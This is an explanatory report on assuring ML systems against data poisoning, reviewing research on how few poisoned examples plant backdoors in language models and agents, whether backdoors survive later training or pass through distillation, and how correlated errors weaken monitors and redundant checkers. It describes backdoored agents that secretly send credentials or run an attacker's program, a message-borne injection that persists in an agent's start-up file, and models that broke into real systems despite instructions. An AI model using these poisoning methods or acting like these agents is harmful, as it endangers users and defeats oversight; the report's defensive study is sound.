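
The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* treats security as a safety requirement only if it affects how dangerous the model's output can be. A backdoor that makes a car speed would qualify. AMLAS also allows a lighter burden on the model if conventional parts provide redundancy, which makes it compatible with the fourth view. However, it takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so a mistake in them carries through every stage. Paterson and colleagues also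 designed it for conventional models such as image classifiers, not for large language models.

### A case for one claim about poisoning

Bloomfield and Rushby want the people who build a case to attack it as well. They call a doubt about any part of the argument a defeater, and the developers must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk before the case is finished. Suppose the mail company wants to claim that *nobody outside the company has used the mail it receives to plant a backdoor that lets malware through the filter*. It might break the claim down as follows.

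| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message labelled "safe" contains malware | Staff opened every attachment in the sealed environment before labelling it | Some malware does nothing while it is under observation | Partial: open a sample again months later with newer tools |
| No outsider changed a message or label afterwards | A signed ledger, and a hash check before training | An outsider could steal an employee's password | Fairly good: two people must approve every change |
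| The filter learned only from these messages | The training script and its log | The developers may have started from pretrained weights | Good: start from random weights and record the seed |
| Correctly labelled mail cannot create a backdoor | None | An attacker can send harmless messages that share a phrase | None that covers every trigger |

The last subclaim is false. An attacker could send 200 harmless messages that all contain the phrase "heron survey, second draft". Staff would open them, find nothing harmful and correctly label them "safe". The filter might still learn to treat the phrase as a sign of safe mail, and then pass malware that contains it.

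The company can reduce this doubt by listing every phrase that appears in many safe messages and no dangerous ones, pasting each into known malware, and checking whether the filter changes its answer. This would probably expose a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, but not one triggered by a subject or a style of writing.

A clean scan wouldn't establish that the filter has no backdoor either. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between what evidence directly measures and the useful claim people want to draw from it, and they expect some established theory to connect the two. No such theory connects a clean scan to the absence of a backdoor.

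If the company accepts the remaining doubt as a residual risk, it accepts that anyone who can send it mail may control the filter. A better choice is to change the claim to *even if the filter has a backdoor, no outside message can run code on a computer that can open customers' records*, which the company can support with tests of the sealed environment. This leads to the fourth view's design without using any levels, which suggests that the two views disagree more about paperwork than about engineering.

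The case can also include checks that continue after deployment. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims. The mail company could count the attachments that the filter marks as safe but misbehave in the sealed environment. A sudden increase might mean that someone is using a backdoor, and the company would learn this without losing any records.

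### Problems with assurance cases

Two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same case. Adler and Klaes discussed their proposal with people from industry, insurers and standards bodies, and they acknowledge that nobody has objective criteria for accepting a case. They cite work that found no plausible justification for relying on existing techniques for quantifying confidence in a case. Suppliers may not want to reveal how their products work. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well enough to write or review a case. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper.

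People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method behind Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters, reports that existing assurance cases have run into difficulty with machine learning and security. The search for doubts is meant to correct this bias, but it only finds doubts that someone thinks of. Before researchers discovered that correctly labelled data can carry a backdoor, the mail company's table would have looked complete.

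A published case can also help an attacker. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* warns that a transparent safety argument gives attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". The mail company's table, for instance, shows them which kind of message to send. The company should show the full case to its auditor and perhaps to major customers, and publish only the main claim and its conditions.

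No published assurance case appears to argue a claim about poisoning all the way down to evidence. The nearest documents are frameworks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* names poisoning as a threat and lists the origin of training data among the evidence that a case can use. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) also name poisoning and describe how to get from security requirements to an overall level of confidence, but their framework is conceptual and they leave testing it on real systems to later work. Until someone publishes a worked case and lets others attack it, it is hard to know whether assurance cases handle poisoning any better than assurance levels do.

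### Grading by the attacker's means

A second proposal keeps levels but bases them on the attacker. Braband describes how IEC 62443 does this. The last column below is an illustration for poisoning and doesn't come from the standard.

| Level | Protection against | A comparable source of poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | An employee who mislabels a batch by mistake |
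| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation | Someone who posts comments for web crawlers to collect |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of such systems | A criminal group that studies how the company collects its training mail |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, the same knowledge and strong motivation | A state that recruits an employee of the data supplier |

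The levels apply separately to seven groups of requirements, such as access control, integrity and confidentiality. A company could therefore require level 4 for the integrity of its training data and level 1 for its confidentiality. Another part of the standard lists the requirements for each level, so engineers don't have to invent their own.

Engineers using a German railway guideline can choose a level without estimating a probability. They score a realistic attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and read a provisional level from a table. They can then subtract one if the attacker would have to be on site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited harm. A criminal with few resources but specific knowledge of the mail company's filter would call for level 3. Poisoning by email works from anywhere and is hard to trace, so the level would stay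 at 3, but it would fall to 2 if the attacker had to visit the office.

This is a more honest way to express a guess about attackers, but it fits poisoning badly in one respect, because each level assumes that measures exist to stop that kind of attacker. An attacker with few resources can buy an expired domain for $60 or post comments automatically. Nobody knows how to keep all such text out of a web-scale training set, so a developer cannot honestly claim even level 2 for that data.

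Banerjee and Aarne observe that no framework yet defines security levels for the integrity of AI models. They take a first step by describing possible attackers' motives, skills, resources and access. They consider states the most likely to attack, and insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely. They also include AI systems that might tamper with their successors' training, but leave criminals off the main list because poisoning a model earns little compared with ransomware or data theft.

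That may be true of the frontier models they have in mind, but not of a mail filter, since a criminal who poisons one can use it to deliver the ransomware. Each system therefore needs its own list of likely attackers, just as it needs its own list of hazards. The list of attackers also needs regular review, because Banerjee and Aarne expect AI tools to let many moderately skilled people mount attacks that once needed a state's resources.

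Braband reports that there is no simple match between these security levels and the integrity levels in safety standards. A consequence-based scheme such as AI-DAL grades how bad the result would be, while IEC 62443 grades how capable an attacker the system must withstand. The mail company could use both. It might decide from the consequences that the sealed environment matters most, then require it to withstand a level 3 attacker and hire testers with comparable skills to try to break out. Grading by attacker works much better for the sealed environment than for the filter, because engineers know how to make a sealed environment harder to escape.

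### Refusing the model some functions

The most direct proposal is to avoid using a learned model where its worst output would be unacceptable. Machinery designers who follow the ISO 12100 standard likewise design a hazard out if they can, add protective devices if they can't, and rely on warnings only for what remains. For similar reasons, Adler and Klaes put avoiding learned models first in their generic case.

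Refusal can apply to a single function. For example, the car maker can stop its vision model from raising the speed above the map's limit. This restriction doesn't require an estimate of how likely poisoning is, and an auditor can verify it by checking what the model's output connects to.

How much is lost by avoiding machine learning depends on what can replace it. For most purposes, a list of speed limits can replace a system that reads road signs. Conventional software cannot replace machine learning for recognising pedestrians, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that guards for a self-driving car may themselves need machine learning to detect other road users. Adler and Klaes warn that rules effectively excluding AI from safety functions could keep out machines that would make workplaces safer.

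The sceptics' view is hard to apply to a model that would also save lives. Suppose a learned model would prevent 100 pedestrian deaths a year in ordinary traffic, but contained a backdoor that an attacker could use to kill people at any time. Whether to refuse the model depends on how often someone would use the backdoor, which the sceptics think nobody can estimate. A regulator could instead estimate how many deaths the worst plausible attack would cause before anyone disabled the model, and compare that with the lives saved. This would still require a judgement, but about the size of an attack rather than its probability.

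The choice is easier when the model adds only convenience, or when nobody could undo its worst action. The mail company can let the filter move a message to a junk folder, because staff can move it back. Letting the filter delete messages would save a little storage, but an attacker could use it to destroy a customer's fraud report before anyone read it.

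## How little poison is enough, and whether it survives later training

How much protection the first two views can offer depends on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. If a backdoor required poisoning 1% of the training data, the attacker would have to place 10 million documents in a set of a billion, and a filter that removed most of them would stop the attack. If a few hundred documents are enough regardless of the set's size, the attack is easy and the filter has to catch almost every one.

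A backdoor planted during pretraining is also useful to an attacker only if it survives the training that developers do afterwards, usually on cleaner data.

### 250 documents at every size tested

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also got half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to plant a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained three models for each combination.

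The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The share an attacker needed therefore fell about twentyfold, while the number of documents stayed the same.

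The same pattern appeared in smaller tests. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoned shares from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into one training step, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

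When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make it switch languages on more than 80% of questions containing the trigger, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula fitted to tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B implies that an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The researchers who fitted it warn that other formulas would fit the data too.

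The number of clean examples doesn't appear in Granziol's formula for the effect of identical poisoned examples, which may explain why clean data helps so little. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn its response to the trigger.

### The number changes with the behaviour and the clean data

The number of poisoned examples needed is near-constant only for a given attack under given training conditions. When Souly and colleagues reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number rose from 20 to 90.

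The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of one to eight billion parameters. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor in a software agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, needed far more. When triggered, the agent did what the user asked but also secretly sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on one four-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

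That threshold is less reassuring than it sounds, because a run that sent the credentials 60% of the time would count as a failed attack. Results near the threshold also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data mixture but different random seeds ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, and the usual measure of training progress barely differed between them. A developer who tries an attack once, sees it fail and concludes that the amount of poison is harmless could easily be wrong.

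Pallakonda and colleagues also found that clean data helps keep a backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were the majority, only seven of 27 stayed within that limit.

Adding clean data to poisoned data can make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced lists containing no German. A second model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, and a model trained on the combined data answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

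The proposed explanation is that the model could not separate the name from the task because every example in the first training set had both, and training tended to link German with continuing lists of numbers. The ordinary lists showed the same task without German, so only the name could account for the German. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest at 30% poison and disappeared at 0% and 100%.

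This result complicates Souly and colleagues' rule but doesn't reverse it, because Clarke and colleagues found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, however much clean data they added. But their work undermines two precautions. Diluting a suspect dataset with clean examples of the same kind may strengthen a backdoor, and training a test model on the suspect data alone may miss it.

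### A backdoor that survives from pretraining to a working agent

Souly and colleagues mostly measured their backdoors immediately after the poisoned training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor from pretraining through to the finished agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent in three stages, all on clean data. The first stage was fine-tuning on instructions and commands, the second was preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer, and the third was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

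The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The researchers tested each agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts containing a trigger and counted how often the answer contained the command. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured after the last training stage.

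| Model | Trigger | Single try | At least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The figure for 32 tries matters when an attacker can try repeatedly, as with an agent that many people use all day. It can't be calculated from the single-try rate. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% would produce it at least once in 32 tries. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare string must work fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

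Without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of clean requests, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of answers on the rare-string tasks. Models trained without poison never issued it. The poisoned models also matched the clean ones on tests of ability.

Clean training did little to remove the ordinary-text backdoor. In the largest model, the 32-try rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before these stages it averaged only 30%, and ranged from 1% to 85% between runs, because the backdoor required the model to act as an agent, which it learned to do during the clean fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have seen very little sign of the backdoor.

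How the attacker writes the poison also matters. Hu and colleagues compared two designs with the same token budget, and the weaker reached 3.2% while the stronger reached 92.7%. The stronger design is also harder to filter.

A poisoned share of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents here. An attacker would have to post on some 380 million pages to place that many, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate of how many comments survive collection and filtering. Hu and colleagues therefore also tried smaller amounts, though with only one training run each. For the largest model and the rare string, the 32-try rate was 20.0% with the full amount (in the run they used for comparison), 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The single-try rates were 4.0%, 0.04% and 0.07%. The rise between 50,000 and 2,500 documents is probably noise. In five more runs with 250 documents, covering all three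 model sizes, the agent never issued the command.

That last result does not necessarily refute Souly and colleagues, because their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200. The 250 documents that produced gibberish contained 420,000 tokens in total, close to the 500,000 in the 2,500 documents that left a faint backdoor in the agent. The agent's behaviour was also harder to learn, and it had to survive three more stages of training.

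### Why clean training switches some backdoors off

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, got nearly the opposite result. They fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but poisoned some of the examples so that a trigger phrase would make the models comply. About 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training with either of two common methods then reduced that rate to almost zero in every model. In the smallest model, even 180 poisoned examples left no measurable backdoor after one of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO).

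The main difference is probably what the clean data taught. Both groups took their preference data from the same published collection, in which people judged which of two answers was less harmful. Training on this data worked directly against Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor, which consisted of giving harmful answers. It had almost nothing to do with the backdoor Hu and colleagues studied, because learning to refuse requests for dangerous advice doesn't teach an agent to ignore a file path.

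Other experiments fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-speaking models to answer German questions in English, and about 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. Clean data that did not oppose the backdoor also worked in one of their tests, but it took about 100,000 examples to wear down a backdoor that made Llama comply with harmful requests.

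Hu and colleagues also used hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents, while Sanderson and colleagues used at most 180 examples. Hu and colleagues' DPO was gentler too, with a fifth of the learning rate and twice the penalty for departing from the earlier model. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

Part of the disagreement may come from how success was measured. Sanderson and colleagues scored answers to 250 held-out prompts. A backdoor that works on 1.8% of single tries, like the rare-string one, would succeed on four or five of them, which looks like almost zero on a chart. With 32 tries per prompt, the backdoor is clearly still present.

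Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that later training only partly removed a backdoor. They started with coding agents whose supplier had inserted a backdoor that worked every time. Clean fine-tuning on similar coding tasks reduced the attack success rate to 20% in a seven-billion-parameter model and 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning then left it at 20% and 8%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove most of the backdoor's effect, and a developer should not expect reinforcement learning to remove the rest. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares the model for later training can keep these rates much higher.

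Sanderson and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion from their results, that clean preference training only deactivates a backdoor. When they poisoned 1% of the preference data as well as about 22 of the fine-tuning examples, the attack success rate after DPO was 100%. The poisoned preference data could account for most of this, since poisoning 1.5% of the preference data alone gave 92.8%. The other method, which first trains a separate model to score answers, provides stronger evidence. With that method, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect alone, but the attack succeeded in the larger models when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too.

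However, in all these runs the poisoned preference training began while the first backdoor was still working. They show that a second dose of poison can preserve or strengthen a working backdoor, but not that it can restore one that has stopped working. Sanderson and colleagues came closer to testing this when they put a stage of clean DPO between the two doses, and the second dose failed to bring the backdoor back. For this kind of backdoor, at least, clean training seems to have removed most of what the second dose needed to restore it.

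Requiring clean later training isn't enough, though. Such training works best when the data opposes the planted behaviour, and the developer doesn't know what that behaviour is. The mail company, for example, would have no reason to collect correctly labelled malware containing the phrase "heron survey, second draft".

### How general damage grows with the share of poison

Poison can also make a model worse at everything, and here the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with varying shares of poisoned text and compared each with a clean model of the same design. Their measure was the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, which approximately followed

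Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. They did not measure backdoors.

Halder and colleagues prove that if training responds smoothly to a little poison, the exponent a should normally be 2, so that halving the poison quarters the damage. Their models instead gave fractional exponents. To explain this, they analysed a simple kind of regression in which a few rare examples carry much of the useful information and training limits how far any one example can pull the result. A looser limit keeps more of the information in the rare examples but gives poison more influence, and the limit that best balances these effects produces a fractional exponent.

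The exponent also depends on how much clean data there is about each feature. In one version of the model, it is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when each feature has only a few clean examples. A filter that removes 99% of the poison would therefore cut the damage to a hundredth with plentiful clean data, but only to a tenth with scarce data. When a feature has few clean examples, a single poisoned one can outweigh them, so removing poison mainly reduces the number of features affected and does little to reduce the damage to features that are still poisoned.

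The regression is a suggestive analogy for real language models, because applying it to actual pretraining requires several assumptions. It is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results, because general damage affects everything the model learns and competes with clean data on every topic, whereas a backdoor concerns one trigger that rarely appears in clean data.

### What these experiments leave open

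The largest model that Souly and colleagues pretrained had 13 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues' largest had four billion. Leading models are far larger and learn from far more text. Both studies suggest that size won't protect a model from poisoning, but nobody has published a pretraining experiment of this kind at the scale of a leading model.

Hu and colleagues' finding that larger models are more vulnerable should also be treated with caution. They trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model saw over six times as much text per parameter as the largest. Individual runs also varied widely, with the 32-try rate for the middle size with the ordinary-text trigger ranging from 24% to 84%.

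Gibberish, a change of language and one fixed command are simple behaviours that are easy to define and count. Hu and colleagues point out that they did not test an agent that inserts a different, subtle flaw into each program it edits. Such an attack might take much more poison, but it might also do more harm at a low success rate, because nobody would notice when it failed.

Finally, the pretraining experiments assume that the poison gets into the training set, since the researchers inserted it themselves, at random positions and after any filtering. An outsider's documents would have to survive filtering and deduplication, and might end up bunched together. Position can matter. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed mostly undid its effect. The estimates of access to web datasets cover how poison might get in, but no published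 experiment has followed it from a post on a live website to a backdoor in a finished model.

### Count or percentage

A limit on backdoor poisoning should be a count rather than a percentage. If the mail company writes "no more than 0.1% of the training messages may be poisoned", it allows 100 bad messages in its present set of 100,000 and 1,000 if the set grows to a million. The attacker needs roughly the same number either way, so the requirement gets weaker as the company collects more mail. The company could even meet a percentage limit by adding clean messages, which removes no poison and, on Clarke and colleagues' evidence, might make the poison more effective. A percentage is suitable for a separate requirement on general accuracy.

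Percentages still help estimate how much data an attacker can reach. Someone who buys expired domains or posts comments controls a certain share of the data the developer collects, so the number of poisoned examples within reach grows with the dataset, while the number needed hardly changes. The developer should multiply that share by the size of the dataset and record the result as the budget. For text, the budget should also be stated in tokens, because one document in Souly et al. was as long as eight in Hu et al.

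The published thresholds are a poor basis for a safe limit because they show that certain amounts of poison are dangerous but don't show that smaller amounts are harmless. One hundred documents failed to make a model produce gibberish, but about 50 examples were enough to create a compliance backdoor in fine-tuning. The attacker's 200 messages fall between those 50 and the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues' agent required, so the mail company can't tell from either result whether its filter is at risk.

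The company can find out more by attacking copies of its own filter with 25, 50, 100 and 200 planted messages, repeating each attack several times because results vary between runs. It should test the filter after the last stage of training and allow as many tries as a real attacker would get. The smallest number that works in any run is an upper limit on what an attacker needs. A skilled attacker may need fewer, so the company should set its limit on accepted messages well below that number.

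For a developer who pretrains on the open web, there is usually no realistic limit on poisoned documents that would rule out a backdoor. At Graf and colleagues' rate of 0.13%, a commenter could in principle reach 1.3 million documents in a set of a billion. That is more than twice the half million in Hu and colleagues' main experiment and over 5,000 times the 250 that produced gibberish. Spam controls would reduce the figure, but they would have to stop more than 99.9% of the comments to bring it near 250. The developer should therefore assume that an attacker can insert enough documents to create a working backdoor, and the rest of the system has to be safe with one in place.

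## Whether safeguards outside the model fail independently of it

The fourth view depends on safeguards that keep working when the model is poisoned, such as the mail company's sealed environment or the car maker's map. A poisoned model can defeat a safeguard through anything they share, such as training data, a computer, a password or the information they act on. Engineers should list what each safeguard shares with the model before relying on the safeguard.

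| Safeguard | What it may share with the model | How a poisoned model could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or physical limit | Computer, permissions, sensor readings | Do harm that the rule allows, or change the rule's settings |
| Monitor built from separate data | Inputs | Do harm in a form that the monitor's data didn't include |
| Second model built from the same data | Training examples, pretrained weights | Rely on a trigger that works on both |
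| Human review | The model's own account of what it did | Leave the harmful action out of the account |

Of the safeguards outside the model, a fixed rule usually has the least in common with it. If a delivery robot's motor can't drive it faster than 6 km/h, the robot won't exceed that speed whatever its model outputs. Rules about money or data are easier to get wrong. A limit of €500 per payment doesn't stop a poisoned model from making 100 payments of €499, so the company also needs a daily limit.

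A rule in the model's instructions depends on the model to apply it, so it is not a safeguard outside the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Satoshi Matsuoka, August 2026) describes cybersecurity tests at Anthropic in which the models' instructions said they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the connection open. Although nobody had planted a backdoor in the models, they broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 runs.

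Matsuoka also cites an experiment with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model run commands on a user's computer. One malicious message could make an agent save the attacker's instructions in its start-up file and pass them on to other agents. Warnings in the agent's instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agent in a temporary sandbox, an isolated environment discarded after use, reduced it to zero. The attack came through messages rather than poisoned training data, but a sandbox restricts an agent in the same way whatever caused its behaviour. None of the 82 public configurations in an accompanying survey had the sandbox switched on.

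### Programs written separately

Engineers have long tried to get independent safeguards by having several teams write their own versions of the same program. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

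Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Programs from both universities failed on the same inputs, so a common teacher doesn't explain the shared failures.

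Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for this problem, but they did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. Some supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

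Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Their 48 accepted programs, written in three programming languages with models from several companies, failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Even when the two faulty programs in a pair were written by different agents, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs.

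Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues found that a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and a vote among three programs failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

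A company that has one coding agent write both its main program and the guard that checks it should expect some of the same mistakes in both. If the agent has a backdoor, it could also put the same deliberate flaw in both.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model from another company may share the first model's failures, and may even be nearly the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company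 has announced any connection between the two models.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

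Comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that for open-ended mathematics and coding questions, estimates based on pairs were too low by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. An engineer combining three checks should count the inputs on which all three fail.

Two checkers that have fewer errors in common are not always safer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that relates the two. If the checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

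p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time. This rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading each model's verdict from its activations. The same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and the different-family pairs 8.9%. With another method, the same-family pairs did slightly better, jointly accepting 8.4% compared with 8.9% for the different-family pairs. Choosing a more accurate checker may therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

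All these studies measured accidental errors. The average correlation between two models' errors is little help in predicting whether they share a backdoor. They may share one almost completely, as Dunnett and colleagues' sign detectors did. If only one model has learned the backdoor, the other may catch the attack, even if the two often make the same accidental errors. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these cases, so the engineer has to find out how each model was made.

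### Poison that passes from one model to another

A second model can pick up a backdoor without seeing any of the attacker's examples. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, started with teachers that answered harmful requests when a particular ordinary word, the trigger, appeared. The students wrote their own answers and were trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. When 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, the attack success rate in the students was as high as 89.2%. Removing the students' harmful answers from the training did not prevent this, because the teacher's probabilities for the remaining answers still carried the backdoor.

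Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found that a backdoor hardly spread from teacher models to student models when the students learned only from the teacher's finished text. The teachers refused almost every request containing the trigger, while these students refused about 1%, roughly the same as before training. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities refused up to 85.5% of these requests.

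However, Fu and colleagues also trained students on finished text, with an attack success rate of 56.7%. The attack probably succeeded because their training prompts included the trigger, so the students saw the teacher's response to it. Mansurov and colleagues gave their students no such examples. Two other papers support this explanation. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that earlier backdoors mostly did not survive distillation because their triggers were rare in the data, but that an attacker who anticipates the data can build a backdoor that survives. According to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a backdoor passes to a student trained on clean data only if the trigger occurs naturally in that data.

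Suppose the mail company wants a second filter to check the first. To save labelling costs, it trains the new filter on the old one's scores for 100,000 recent messages. If none of those messages contains "heron survey, second draft", the new filter probably won't learn the backdoor. But the attacker can send 500 harmless messages containing the phrase, which would make up 0.5% of the data. At that share, attacks on the student models in Fu and colleagues' experiments already succeeded 32–72% of the time. A mail filter might need a larger or smaller share. The company can avoid the problem by having staff label a separate collection of messages.

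Preferences can spread more easily than backdoors, as they did in Draganov and colleagues' dataset of short answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which a model told to be obsessed with cats continued lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists sometimes began to favour cats. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), preferences for animals passed to students in all eight new tasks, though unevenly. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed almost every time and one for giraffes never did. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) tested paraphrased sentences, and the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18 when they contradicted the preference.

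These results make it risky to train a monitor on text from the model it will check, but they don't show that backdoors spread in the same way. Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge of exam questions passed from a teacher model to its student through lists of numbers but a backdoor did not, probably because broad knowledge affects many of the teacher's outputs and a backdoor affects only the triggered ones. Most evidence on hidden preferences also comes from teachers and students built from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

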